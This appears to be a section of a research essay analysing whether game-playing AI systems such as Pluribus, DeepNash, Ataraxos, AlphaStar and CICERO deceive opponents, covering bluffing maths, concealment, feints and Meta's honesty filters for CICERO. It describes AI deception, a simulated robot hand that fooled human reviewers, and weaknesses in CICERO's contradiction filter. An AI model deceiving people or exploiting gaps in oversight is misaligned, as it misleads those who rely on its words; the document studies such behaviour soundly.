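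In the worked example, bluffs emerge from this arithmetic. Suppose that early in training the bettor never bluffs and the caller always folds. Whenever the bettor checks a worthless hand, the program calculates that a bet would have earned 1 chip more. The regret for not betting builds up, and the bettor starts to bluff. As bluffs become more common, calling becomes better than folding, so the caller calls more and bluffing stops being profitable. The strategies keep swinging back and forth, but in a two-player zero-sum game their average over all the rounds approaches an equilibrium.

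There is no such proof for six-player poker, and Brown and Sandholm settled for a program, Pluribus, that beat people in practice. They computed its basic strategy in eight days on one 64-core server and estimated that renting the server would cost about $144. Pluribus uses this strategy for most of the first round of betting, then searches for a better one as the hand develops.

Pluribus's search accounts for what its own bets reveal. Pluribus tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each hand it might hold. It works out a strategy for all of those hands, balanced so that its actions don't reveal its cards, and only then picks an action for the hand it actually has. In the worked example, it would settle on "bet every winner and half the worthless hands" before taking into account which kind it held.

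When Pluribus bluffs, it has its real cards as an input, and it also computes the range of hands that an observer who knew its strategy would consider possible. It has no comparable model of any particular opponent, because its strategy does not respond to how the people at the table have been playing. It would go on bluffing someone who never folded. Bluffs survived training because they were profitable, but during a match Pluribus doesn't check whether they are fooling anyone. That is a reason to place it no higher than learned tricks on Mitchell's scale of animal deception.

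Programs can learn to bluff without minimising regret. In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) trained two programs against each other for 100,000 hands of a small poker game with one private card each and one shared card. One program minimised regret, and the other used ordinary reinforcement learning, estimating from experience how much each action would earn. In another 100,000 test hands, both raised with weak cards. The regret minimiser did so more often, but their bluffs made the opponent fold at similar rates. The training was too short to reach an equilibrium, so some of those raises may have been bad play.

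Začiragić and colleagues describe such bluffing as "a byproduct of optimal play" rather than psychological manipulation. Their formal definition requires that the hand be weaker than an observer would expect from the action, and that the action earn more than checking or calling would. The equilibrium bluff in the worked example meets only the first condition, since it earns exactly what a check does. Requiring each bluff to earn more on its own excludes the bluffs that game theory recommends, which make money by making other bets more profitable.

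### Ten thousand hands against professionals

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in 2019 against 13 professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. Over 12 days, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five of them at a time. Each professional kept the same alias throughout, so the players could study one another's habits without knowing who was who. The researchers divided $50,000 among the professionals, paying each between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand depending on results. They did not try to hide which player was Pluribus (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*).

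Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. This figure is adjusted for much of the luck of the cards by estimating what Pluribus would have won with the other hands it might have held. The result was significant on a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.028), which checks only whether Pluribus was ahead. A two-sided 95% interval runs from just below zero to nearly 10 big blinds, so the experiment is good evidence that Pluribus was winning, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

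In a second experiment, two professionals, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information about who their opponents were, so they couldn't deliberately collude against the human. Pluribus won an average of 3.3 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5 (*p* = 0.014). Elias lost 4.0 and Ferguson 2.5, though Ferguson's loss was small enough that it could have been bad luck.

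Neither experiment measured deception. The researchers recorded bets and winnings, but did not ask the players what they thought Pluribus was holding when they folded. A program can also win money without anybody misjudging its bluffs. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake by opponents. Some choices lose money outright against perfect play, such as calling with a hand that has almost no chance. Others are reasonable choices made too often or too seldom. An equilibrium player profits from the first kind but gains nothing from the second, which includes calling too few bluffs in the worked example. Pluribus was not guaranteed to be playing an equilibrium with six at the table, but we still can't infer from its overall win rate how often its opponents held false beliefs.

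As for consent, the players knew that they were facing a machine, and had accepted its bluffs as fully as one another's.

### "It's really about math"

One of Pluribus's bluffs is recorded in enough detail to compare with the theory. *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually* (Hernandez, 2019) describes a hand in which Pluribus held the ace and two of clubs. It bet after the first three shared cards and again after the fourth, and one opponent, Linus Loeliger, stayed in. After the last card, Pluribus had nothing better than an ace, and it bet its remaining $6,550 into a pot of $7,200. Loeliger folded a pair of kings, which would have won.

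The bet was about 0.9 times the pot. By the formula above, folding and calling would be equally good for Loeliger if 32% of such bets were bluffs. The formula applies to a hand that beats every bluff and loses to everything else, which roughly describes his pair. He may have wrongly thought that bluffs were rarer than this, or he may have had the odds exactly right and folded anyway. The cards alone don't show which, and Hernandez could not reach him for comment.

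Brown told Hernandez that bluffing is "really about math", though people think of it as "a very human ability" that depends on looking into the other person's eyes. He explained that Pluribus had learned in self-play that it could win with a weak hand by betting and making its opponent fold. In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, he put more weight on being unpredictable, since opponents would fold to a program that bet only its good hands. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the same two reasons for bluffing. The article adds that the program "doesn't see bluffing as a lie". A bluff isn't a lie on the usual definition, but there is no reason to think that Pluribus has any view of bluffing.

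In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown also said that his team had looked for an equilibrium that nobody could beat even if they knew the program's policy. This is the best argument for treating poker bluffs as different from ordinary deception, because a strategy that holds up when opponents know it does not depend on anyone having false beliefs. The argument applies fully to Libratus's two-player game, but for Pluribus's game such an equilibrium was only an aspiration. Elias, who lost to Pluribus, had a similar view of its main strength, which was its ability to randomize its actions. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he said that people try to do this too, but most can't do it consistently.

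The makers sometimes used the language of deception. Sandholm told Hernandez that a poker player has to consider "whether your adversary is trying to deceive you". Von Neumann once spoke of bluffing alongside "little tactics of deception".

Park and colleagues go further. Their evidence that Pluribus learned to deceive is a Carnegie Mellon video of one hand, in which Pluribus made a large bet of a kind that usually means strength and its opponents folded. They conclude that an ability to "strategically misrepresent information" helped it to reach superhuman level. (They also say that it did so in heads-up, or two-player, poker. That was Libratus's achievement.)

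A single hand can't establish a systematic pattern, and Carnegie Mellon University presumably chose this one, which it captioned "a massive bluff", because it was spectacular. But Pluribus balances its play across every hand it might hold, so it bluffs regularly, and it does so because bluffing helped it to win in training. Its bluffing therefore meets two of the three parts of Park and colleagues' definition. They infer the third part, false beliefs, from the opponents' folds, and that inference is sound only if belief is defined by behaviour.

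Brown's remark about mathematics is therefore a weak reply to them, since deception as they define it could also be "about math." The argument about publishing the strategy is the better reply.

### Exploiting an opponent's mistakes

That reply fails once a program adjusts to a particular opponent. In the worked example, suppose the caller correctly thinks one bet in three is a bluff but calls only 30% of the time. A bluff now earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 chips on average, so a bettor who notices this should bet every worthless hand. Half of all bets are then bluffs, while the caller still thinks a third are. The bettor's average rises from 0.75 to 0.85 chips, but only until the caller finds out. She would then call every bet, and the average would drop to 0.50.

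Her belief that two in three bets are made with a winning hand is now wrong over the long run as well as in single hands, and the bettor's extra profit depends on her error. This is a much clearer case of systematically false belief than the equilibrium bluff.

The same can happen without any bluffs. If the caller habitually calls 70% of the time, a bluff loses 0.4 chips on average, so the bettor should stop bluffing. Every bet is then made with a winning hand, but the caller still suspects that one in three is a bluff. The bettor again averages 0.85 chips, now by betting honestly against someone who expects bluffs. So how often a program bluffs is a poor measure of how much it deceives.

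Libratus and Pluribus did neither of these things. In *Science AMA Series*, a public question session, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said that Libratus used no statistics about its opponents and never looked at the cards they revealed. Between days of play, it repaired weak points in its own strategy rather than looking for weak points in theirs. Pluribus played a fixed strategy throughout. Brown and Sandholm gave two practical reasons for this. A program that departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent can be exploited in turn, and the existing methods needed far more hands than a person does to learn an opponent's habits.

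Neither reason is permanent. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) points out that equilibrium play wins less than it could against weak opponents, and researchers have worked on modelling opponents since at least 2005. Unlike Pluribus, a program that modelled its opponents well would have a motive to keep them mistaken about it.

### Language models at the table

General-purpose language models play poker quite differently. Provost and colleagues found that the models they tested seemed to try to get the most out of the cards they held, without considering what they would have done with other cards. As a result, GPT-5.3, the best of them, bluffed too little when reraising an opening bet. It reraised only with its very best hands, so an alert opponent could have read its strength from the raise. General reasoning ability and having read about poker don't automatically produce the balanced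 bluffing of Pluribus.

Dai and colleagues report that larger models can still take money from opponents who are themselves far from equilibrium. They also describe a problem with counting bluffs. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, reasoned correctly that a ten and a three made a weak hand and that it should fold, but then raised. This would look like a bluff to an opponent, but the model had failed to follow its own advice.

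Language models write out their reasoning, so researchers can look there for signs that a player took its hand to be weak. Pluribus's bets can't show this. In *Poker Arena*, seven models played 1,000 hands against one another. The researchers counted a bet or raise as a bluff if it came after the first round of betting and the hand had less than a 35% chance of winning. Another language model read the player's reasoning and judged whether it showed awareness that the hand was weak. By this count, Grok 4 bluffed six times. The judging model found this awareness in all six cases, and four of the bluffs made every opponent fold.

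Singla and colleagues treat any score based on fewer than 20 bluffs as low-confidence, and this one is based on six. The written reasoning also may not be what produced the bet. Even if it was, the intentional definition requires both knowing that one's own hand is weak and betting in order to make somebody think it is strong, and the judge model was not asked about the second part.

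## Concealment and feints in Stratego and StarCraft

In poker, the rules keep a player's cards hidden at least until the end of the hand. Stratego and StarCraft players have more control over what their opponents learn. A Stratego player can keep a strong piece still to hide its rank, or use a weak piece to threaten a stronger one. A StarCraft player can keep an army out of sight or march it past an enemy lookout so that it is seen.

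### Hiding the true and showing the false

Writers on military deception distinguish between hiding something real and showing something false. Barton Whaley, who wrote *Cheating and Deception* (1982) with J. Bowyer Bell, based his theory on examples from war and conjuring, and consulted poker players, quarterbacks and con artists. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) reports his view that every deception involves both hiding and showing. For example, a Stratego player who chases a strong piece with a weak one hides the weak piece's rank and suggests a false one. But hiding can also happen alone, as when a piece stays put.

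Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig instead classified deceptions by their effect on the victim. Some increase ambiguity, leaving the victim unsure what to believe, while others reduce it by making one wrong answer look right. A feint reduces ambiguity, since it works best when the opponent feels sure where the attack will come.

Daniel and Herbig also counted secrecy and camouflage as deception, which is too broad for a game whose rules require hidden pieces. Both theories define deception as deliberate. They are useful for describing what a program does, but not for determining whether it meant to mislead anyone.

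### What a Stratego piece gives away

Each Stratego player has a Flag, six Bombs and 33 movable pieces, most of which have a rank, from the Scout (2) up to the Marshal (10). Moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle, which reveals both pieces and removes the weaker one, or both if they are equal. The Spy loses to almost everything, but it captures the Marshal if it attacks first. A player usually wins by capturing the other side's Flag.

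The winner of a battle therefore loses some secrecy. Moving a piece also gives information away, because Bombs and Flags can't move and only Scouts can move more than one square at a time. Perolat and colleagues give a formula for what a player can infer from the rules alone about a hidden piece that has moved. The probability that it is of a given type is the number of unrevealed pieces of that type divided by the number of unrevealed pieces that can move. Before any battles, this is 1/33 (about 3%) for the Marshal and 8/33 (about 24%) for a Scout. Opponents have to infer anything more from how a player uses the piece, and the player can exploit that by bluffing.

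### How DeepNash hides its pieces

DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, can generate billions of set-ups. It nearly always puts the Flag on the back row, usually with Bombs around it, but occasionally leaves it unguarded. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the program, approves of this because it makes the Flag harder to find late in the game. Perolat and colleagues show four set-ups from its games on Gravon. They describe the variety as a way to avoid being exploited and do not call it deception.

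They also describe two games in which DeepNash seemed to value secrecy above material. In one, it had lost a 7 and an 8 (a Major and a Colonel) and was behind in pieces. But the opponent's 10, 9 and several other strong pieces had been revealed, while none of DeepNash's remaining pieces had been, and only two of them had moved. The network valued the position at 0.403 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). That corresponds to a winning chance of about 70%, and DeepNash won.

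In the other game, DeepNash could have captured a 6 with its 9. It gave some probability to three moves, none of which was the capture. Perolat and colleagues think DeepNash was probably protecting the 9's identity. That is plausible, but the capture might have been a bad move for another reason, such as exposing the 9 to attack. They could have checked by giving the network the same position with the 9 already revealed, so that capturing the 6 would reveal nothing new about the 9.

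### A Scout that chased a Colonel

The DeepNash paper has a section called "Deceptive behavior and bluffing", which describes three bluffs, one example of each type:

- DeepNash chased the opponent's 8 with a hidden Scout, as a player might with the 10. The opponent led the Scout towards their Spy and attacked it, losing the Spy.
- DeepNash moved its hidden 10, and the opponent attacked it with an 8, apparently taking it for a weak piece. The opponent lost the 8.
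- DeepNash moved a hidden Scout close to the opponent's 10, as if it were a Spy. This helped DeepNash to capture a 5 with its 7 a few moves later.

Perolat and colleagues do not report how often DeepNash bluffed in its 50 ranked games. They say they use words such as "deception" for convenience, to describe how a human observer might interpret the play.

The first bluff is the most convincing. Attacking with a Spy makes sense only if the target might well be the Marshal, because the Spy would lose to nearly any other piece that can move. Under the rules alone, a Scout was much more likely than the Marshal early in the game, so the opponent had probably drawn the wrong conclusion from the chase. The attack is better evidence of a false belief than a fold in poker, because a player may fold while knowing the odds.

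The second is harder to classify. Perolat and colleagues call it "negative bluffing", which means pretending a piece is weaker than it is. But advancing a strong piece on the enemy hardly disguises it, and the opponent may just have guessed wrong. Such mistakes are more likely against a player who is known to bluff with weak pieces, just as poker players get more calls on their good hands if they sometimes bluff.

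### Ataraxos and its unusual bluffs

Ataraxos, the superhuman Stratego program from 2025, also bluffs. Players told Sokota and colleagues that it used some bluffs less often than people do and used others that people consider too risky. They also said that its moves revealed little about its pieces and that its set-ups were less predictable than those of human players. In about a third of its set-ups, Bombs do not enclose the Flag.

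These are players' impressions rather than counts, but the records of all 20 games against Pim Niemeijer are public, so somebody could count the bluffs. Counting the successful ones would be harder, because a player may attack a disguised piece as a calculated gamble.

The evidence from Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side in which good play requires more bluffing, is indirect. Ataraxos beat three of the four top-ranked Barrage players in 50-game series, which it probably couldn't have done without bluffing well.

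Niemeijer's result also suggests that Ataraxos did not depend on surprising its opponent, since he had 20 games to learn its habits. DeepNash's opponents on Gravon had no such chance. Sokota and colleagues point out that these players did not know they were playing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy, and that most strong players had left the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including one to Niemeijer. Its bluffs on Gravon may therefore have worked partly because its opponents there were weaker.

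### Where the claim about AlphaStar's feints comes from

Park and colleagues write that AlphaStar's "game data demonstrate" that it learned to feint, by which they mean that it sent forces to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there. They cite a January 2019 Vox news article by Kelsey Piper, not an analysis of game data. *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game* (pbokelly, 2019) quotes the article's opening, which describes the live demonstration in which DeepMind presented AlphaStar's games against two professionals.

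Park and colleagues cite the article to support their claim that feinting helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8% of active players. But that figure comes from DeepMind's October 2019 paper on a later version, which it had retrained under tighter limits. The article dates from January, so it can't be evidence that the later version feinted or that feints helped it win.

AlphaStar's success in the January games also has other possible explanations. It won ten games and lost one, and both sides played Protoss, one of StarCraft's three species. TLO, one of the two professionals it faced, normally played Zerg (Irpan 2019). AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than either man, according to the match report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*. Yet many observers thought it won because it controlled its units faster and more accurately than any human could. Korzekwa (2019)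 examined this complaint in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* and judged it mostly correct.

AlphaStar also did things its opponents had not seen before, such as building far more of certain units than a professional would. The AI researcher Vanessa Volz told Rock Paper Shotgun (*Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*) that this made it unclear whether AlphaStar had been "out-thinking or rather out-surprising the human player". An unfamiliar strategy can defeat people without leading them to believe anything false.

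### A diversion or an abandoned attack?

Suppose a replay shows a dozen of AlphaStar's units marching towards an enemy base and turning back before they fight. They may have been a diversion, or AlphaStar may have given up a real attack when it saw the defenders, or recalled the units to protect its own base. All three would look much the same in the replay. A diversion is more likely if another army attacks elsewhere while this happens, but players often attack in two places and abandon the attack that is going badly.

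With a working copy of the program, researchers could replay the situation many times and change what the opponent could see. A diversion works only if the opponent notices it, whereas most attacks go better unnoticed. If the units set out mainly when an enemy lookout was watching the route, they were probably meant to be seen. If they set out either way and turned back only on meeting strong defences, the move was probably an abandoned attack.

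The lookout would have to be visible to AlphaStar too. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that the program receives a list of the units it can observe, so it could not respond to one it had not seen.

Even if AlphaStar were confirmed to feint, misleading opponents might not be the reason the feint survived training. AlphaStar first learned from human games, and human players feint. It may have copied the manoeuvre and kept it through later training, which discouraged it from straying too far from human play.

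Researchers can now train a strong program for this kind of game without human games, which allows a cleaner test of whether a program learns to feint on its own. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for a simpler real-time strategy game with hidden information, using self-play and a reward only for winning. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. If a program trained this way sent troops out mainly when the opponent could see them, it could not have learned to do so by imitating people.

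### The five questions applied

The table applies the five test questions to DeepNash's hidden 9, the Scout that chased an 8, and the feint that Park and colleagues attribute to AlphaStar.

| Question | Hidden 9 | Scout posing as a 10 | AlphaStar's feint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the other side form a false belief? | No evidence of one; they remained ignorant | Very probably, since they attacked with a Spy | Unknown |
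| Is the pattern regular? | Probably in that position; no wider count | Unknown; one example of this type | Unknown |
| Does it persist because it pays? | Probably, but untested | Probably, but untested | Unknown; it may be copied |
| Does the program represent the truth? | Yes, the piece's rank is in its input | Yes, for the same reason | Unclear |
| Did the other side accept this kind of play? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

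Keeping the 9 hidden was concealment, because DeepNash passed up a capture but gave the opponent no misleading evidence about the piece. The Scout bluff is a much better candidate for deception, although one example can't establish the regular pattern that Park and colleagues' own definition requires. DeepNash learned only from the results of self-play, so it probably learned such bluffs because they helped it win.

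The fourth question is hardest to answer for the feint. DeepNash receives the rank of its own Scout as input, however it plays the piece. A feint misrepresents what the player plans to do next, and AlphaStar chooses its actions one after another, so it may not have a plan when the troops set out. A researcher would need evidence from inside the network that, at that point, AlphaStar had already decided not to attack.

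People who play Stratego consent to hidden ranks and bluffs, but DeepNash's opponents on Gravon had not agreed to play a machine.

### Can a network aim at a belief it does not model?

Perolat and colleagues say that DeepNash has no explicit model of its opponent, meaning that it does not calculate which hidden pieces the opponent is likely to have. To try to give the opponent a false belief, it would seem to need a different estimate, of what the opponent thinks about DeepNash's pieces.

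Ataraxos has a separate network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, but none that predicts the opponent's beliefs. Before each move, it samples possible arrangements of those pieces. It then plays out each candidate move up to 40 turns ahead, using its own move network for both sides. The simulated opponent chooses its moves without seeing Ataraxos's hidden pieces. A bluff that tends to draw mistakes from this opponent will score well, even though no part of the calculation explicitly represents the opponent being fooled.

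A program can also mislead people without representing them. Park and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that researchers trained to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human reviewers approved of what they saw. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping from that angle. This fooled the reviewers, though the program had no awareness of them. Chasing with Scouts could be a similar habit that self-play reinforced because it won games.

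There are some reasons to suspect that DeepNash's bluffing is more than habit. Its input includes the probabilities that an opponent could assign to each of DeepNash's pieces from the rules alone. These probabilities don't change when a Scout poses as a 10 by chasing another piece, because they aren't based on what the chase suggests. But the network also receives the last 40 moves, so it could have learned to estimate how the Scout looks to an opponent.

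A little evidence suggests that telling DeepNash more accurately what its opponent could infer changed how it bluffed. DeepMind adjusted the network's input for games against people. The developers assumed, for example, that a Marshal would always attack a known 8 or 9 if nothing could recapture it. If one of DeepNash's hidden pieces passed up such a chance, they changed the input to show that the opponent could tell that the piece was not the Marshal. Perolat and colleagues observed that this helped to avoid "some types of inconsistent bluffing", but they give no figures, and the adjustment did not significantly improve DeepNash's results against a copy without it.

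Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a program can intend to cause a decision without modelling beliefs, because intention depends only on how the program's behaviour relates to its effects. The definition can therefore be applied to a policy network, but determining whether the network represents the opponent's mistake requires other evidence.

DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so researchers can no longer test it. Ataraxos is a better subject because its code is public and training it costs less than $8,000 at 2025 prices.

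One experiment could test whether Ataraxos's bluffing depends on what the opponent could believe. It would compare two versions of positions in which Ataraxos could chase a known 8 with a hidden Scout. In the first, Ataraxos's 10 and 9 are also hidden. In the second, the opponent has already seen both elsewhere on the board, so it can work out that no hidden piece capable of moving outranks the 8. If Ataraxos chased just as often in the second version, it would not be relying on the opponent to mistake the Scout for a stronger piece. If it chased much less often, the bluff would depend on that mistake being possible, though Ataraxos might still have learned only a rule of thumb, such as chasing with Scouts while its 10 is hidden.

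Researchers would have to look inside the network to tell whether it follows a rule of thumb or estimates the opponent's beliefs. They could train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activity the probability the opponent assigns to the Scout being the 10. In self-play, they could get this probability by running the existing belief network from the opponent's side of the board.

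A successful probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers would also have to alter the activity it reads, as if the opponent had recognised the Scout, and see whether the chase stopped. The most telling result would be if the same change also disrupted other bluffs, such as a Scout posing as a Spy. That would suggest that Ataraxos uses a general estimate of what its opponent believes instead of a collection of separate tricks.

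## What Meta meant by an honest CICERO, and how it was built

To learn whether a Stratego program chooses moves to influence its opponent's beliefs, researchers have to interpret the activity inside its network. CICERO is easier to examine because it passes its planned moves to its language model as a list of ordinary Diplomacy orders. Meta's claims about CICERO's honesty depend on this design, but Meta's staff made some of those claims much more strongly than others.

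### What the team claimed

In their paper, Bakhtin and colleagues claimed only that CICERO was "largely honest and helpful". Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, went further in a tweet quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a December 2022 commentary. He wrote that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that all its messages matched actions it was currently planning, though "sometimes it changes its mind".

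The team said much the same in a public question session on 8 December 2022, answering as MetaAI_Official. It said CICERO might settle on different moves from those it had discussed, but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, said CICERO had only ever "lied" by accident. He said its messages reflected its plans when it sent them, and the plans changed later.

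Meta's publicity left out most of the qualifications. The Meta AI project page presented CICERO's "use of honesty" as a strength, and a promotional video used the phrase "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative". Noam Brown was more guarded in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*. He said that deception "exists on a spectrum" and that the team was filtering out the most extreme forms, but that CICERO would still "strategically leave out information".

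The team's reasons for avoiding lies were largely practical. According to Popular Science, early versions that deceived more did poorly. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* reproduces a comment by Adam Lerer, another of the researchers, saying that they had abandoned deception partly because CICERO "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying". Goff told Vice that CICERO "performs better when it doesn't lie", even when that means openly telling a player that it is about to attack them. He also said that its language model had to overcome the human lying in its training data.

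The published comparisons don't confirm Goff's account, though it deserves some weight because he watched CICERO closely and knows the game as well as anyone. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, tested altered versions of CICERO against six programs that imitated people. Versions without the honesty controls or the message filters did as well or better, because they sent more messages and the imitators responded to friendly messages regardless of their content. As Brown and colleagues point out, this is a defect of the imitators, but it means these simulations can't show that honesty helps CICERO play better.

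Goff also told Vice that CICERO, like the best human players, "learned" that lying is a poor strategy. This is misleading, because the researchers built the controls that made CICERO more honest.

### How CICERO played a turn

CICERO begins by predicting what the other players will do. A model trained on human games reads the board and CICERO's conversations, and assigns a probability to each set of orders a player might give. A planning algorithm called piKL then adjusts these probabilities, on the assumption that each player wants a high score but also tends to behave as people do. Bakhtin and colleagues write player *i*'s goal as:

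U<sub>i</sub> = u<sub>i</sub>(π<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>−i</sub>) − λ D<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>i</sub> ‖ τ<sub>i</sub>)

Here π<sub>i</sub> is the player's strategy, π<sub>−i</sub> is everyone else's strategies, and u<sub>i</sub> is the player's expected score. The last term penalizes departures from τ<sub>i</sub>, the prediction of what a person would do. D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart π<sub>i</sub> and τ<sub>i</sub> are, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

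Suppose Germany has promised to leave a border alone. Given the conversation, the model of human play predicts an 80% chance that Germany keeps its word and a 20% chance that it attacks. Suppose too that an attack would raise Germany's expected score by 0.05, on a scale where outright victory is worth 1. With λ at 0.05, piKL multiplies the odds of an attack by about 2.7, which raises the probability to 40%. With λ at 0.3 the probability rises only to 23%, and with λ at 0.001 an attack is practically certain. CICERO draws on a range of values roughly this wide, so it allows for both loyal and opportunistic players without ever having to decide whether Germany's message was a lie.

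Next, CICERO chooses its own orders. It picks the action a<sub>i</sub> that gives the highest value of:

u<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>−i</sub>) + 0.003 × log τ<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>)

The first term is the score CICERO expects from the action, given its predictions about the other players. In the second, τ<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that a person in CICERO's place would take that action after the same conversations. This second term favours acting in line with what CICERO has said, but its weight is small.

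For example, suppose CICERO has promised to support England. The model gives an 80% chance that a person in its place would provide the support, and a 2% chance that they would attack England instead. The logarithms differ by about 3.7, so the second term favours keeping the promise by 0.011. CICERO will therefore break its word if attacking raises its expected score by more than 1.1 percentage points, in a game where the average player scores 14.3%. Brown and colleagues say that the term made CICERO prefer consistency with its dialogue when several actions had similar values, but a term this small could do little more.

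The term reflects what people did after similar conversations, and people sometimes broke their promises, so it doesn't directly measure promise-keeping either. If the model assigned a 40% chance to support and 20% to an attack, the advantage of keeping the promise would shrink to 0.002.

CICERO generates each message from an intent, which is a set of planned moves for itself and the player it is addressing. Its own part is the action it has already chosen. For the other player's part, CICERO considers moves that the player might plausibly make and that a person might plausibly talk about, then selects the one that would help CICERO most. A 2.7-billion-parameter language model drafts messages from the intent, the board and the conversation so far.

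Several filters check the drafts. The largest, a set of 16 classifiers that detect nonsense such as references to moves that never happened, rejected 53% of drafts in the league games. Some mistakes still got through in testing. Meta AI published an exchange in which CICERO, as Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move.

CICERO replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan. In one of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples, CICERO plays France and has proposed a truce to England. If England agrees, CICERO predicts with 85% confidence that England will withdraw, and pulls back its own fleet as agreed. If England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO attacks Edinburgh. This change of plan isn't dishonest, because England has refused the truce.

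CICERO needed 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message, which was a long time in the league's short negotiations. Brown and colleagues therefore gave each conversation its own machine and used one more to update CICERO's orders. An incoming message interrupted only the machine handling the conversation with its sender. If Germany proposed a new deal while CICERO was writing to England, the message to England could be based on a slightly older plan. Lewis's statement that all messages matched current plans was thus only approximately true of the version that played in the league.

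### Teaching the language model to mean what it wrote

A language model that imitates Diplomacy players will learn to lie, because some of them lied. Choosing a plan before writing messages does not solve this on its own. Suppose a human playing England promised to support Germany into Sweden and then attacked Germany instead. If the training data pairs that promise with the moves England made, the model learns to promise support when it plans to attack.

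Meta paired each message with the moves it implied. Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the moves its sender and recipient would most likely make if they said nothing more after it. To label nearly 13 million messages this way, they trained another model to predict the moves that would follow a conversation.

That labelling model also needed examples in which words and moves agreed, so the researchers removed the turns that looked most dishonest from its training data. They had no record of who had lied. Instead they used an earlier dialogue model to estimate how likely it was that one player would accuse another at the start of the next turn, with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". Brown and colleagues define the lie score of a turn as:

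L(s<sub>t</sub>, D<sub>t</sub>) = max<sub>i,j</sub> Σ<sub>m∈M</sub> P<sub>i→j</sub>(m | s<sub>t+1</sub>, D<sub>t</sub>)

M is a set of such accusations. P<sub>i→j</sub>(m | s<sub>t+1</sub>, D<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that player *i* would send accusation *m* to player *j*, given the turn's dialogue D<sub>t</sub> and the position s<sub>t+1</sub> that followed. The score is the highest total of these probabilities for any pair of players. The researchers dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

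This was an ingenious but rough way to find lies without human labels. Players are just as likely to be accused when they made a sincere promise and then saw a better move, and unlikely to be accused when the victim would never notice the lie. The researchers also chose the 5% cut-off themselves, so it is not an estimate of how often people lie in Diplomacy.

The cut removed liars' messages only from the labelling model's training data. The dialogue model, which writes CICERO's messages, trained on almost all the human messages, including lies, but each lie now had a label that matched its words. England's false promise to Germany was labelled "support Germany into Sweden", so the model learned from it how to express a plan to give support.

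The labels fitted the messages well. On a test set of 194 messages the researchers had labelled by hand, the predicted moves included the right ones 97% of the time, compared with 77% for the simplest version of the method. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised the figure to 87%. Following the real message with two made-up ones, in which both players confirmed that they had entered the orders, raised it to 93%. Removing the suspicious turns added only the last four points, or about eight messages.

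Meta next tested whether CICERO's own messages matched its plans. Two expert players rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the dialogue model in 126 situations. They judged 92.9% of messages consistent with the plan when the model received intents, 83.3% when it received only the board and the conversation, and 76.2% when it received only the conversation. The experts belonged to the research team and had picked the situations because they were interesting, but they did not know which version had written each message. The intents clearly helped, though nine of the 126 messages written with them still contradicted the plan.

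The method is probably weakest when CICERO plans an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom warn the players they are about to attack, so the model had few examples of how to put a hostile plan into words. Its messages were therefore likely to be least reliable when the other player most needed the truth.

### The filter for contradictions

Another filter rejected messages that conflicted with CICERO's plan. A model that predicts orders from dialogue estimated the probability of CICERO's planned orders before and after each message, and the filter rejected the message if that probability fell by more than 0.005. In principle this is stricter than a check for false statements, because it would also reject a truthful but soothing remark that made a planned attack look less likely.

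Brown and colleagues report that the filter caught 65% of messages that contradicted the plan, or 13 of only 20. Those 20 were among 1,013 messages that an early version of CICERO had generated in games against people. A 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 43% to 82%, and this range probably overstates the filter's performance because the researchers used the same messages to set its threshold. The filter also rejected 24% of the other messages.

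If the finished program made such mistakes at the same rate, about one contradictory message per game would have got past this filter. That fits with what Bakhtin and colleagues admitted, that CICERO "occasionally" contradicted its plans. Jonathan May, a co-author of the later study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, was much harsher in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), where he called what CICERO said over a game "garbage" that did not reflect what it was doing.

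The filter may also have had a blind spot. If its threshold was an absolute drop in probability, as the description suggests, it could never reject a message when the planned orders already looked less than 0.5% likely, because their probability could not fall that far. A surprise attack on a trusting ally is the kind of plan that would look this unlikely.

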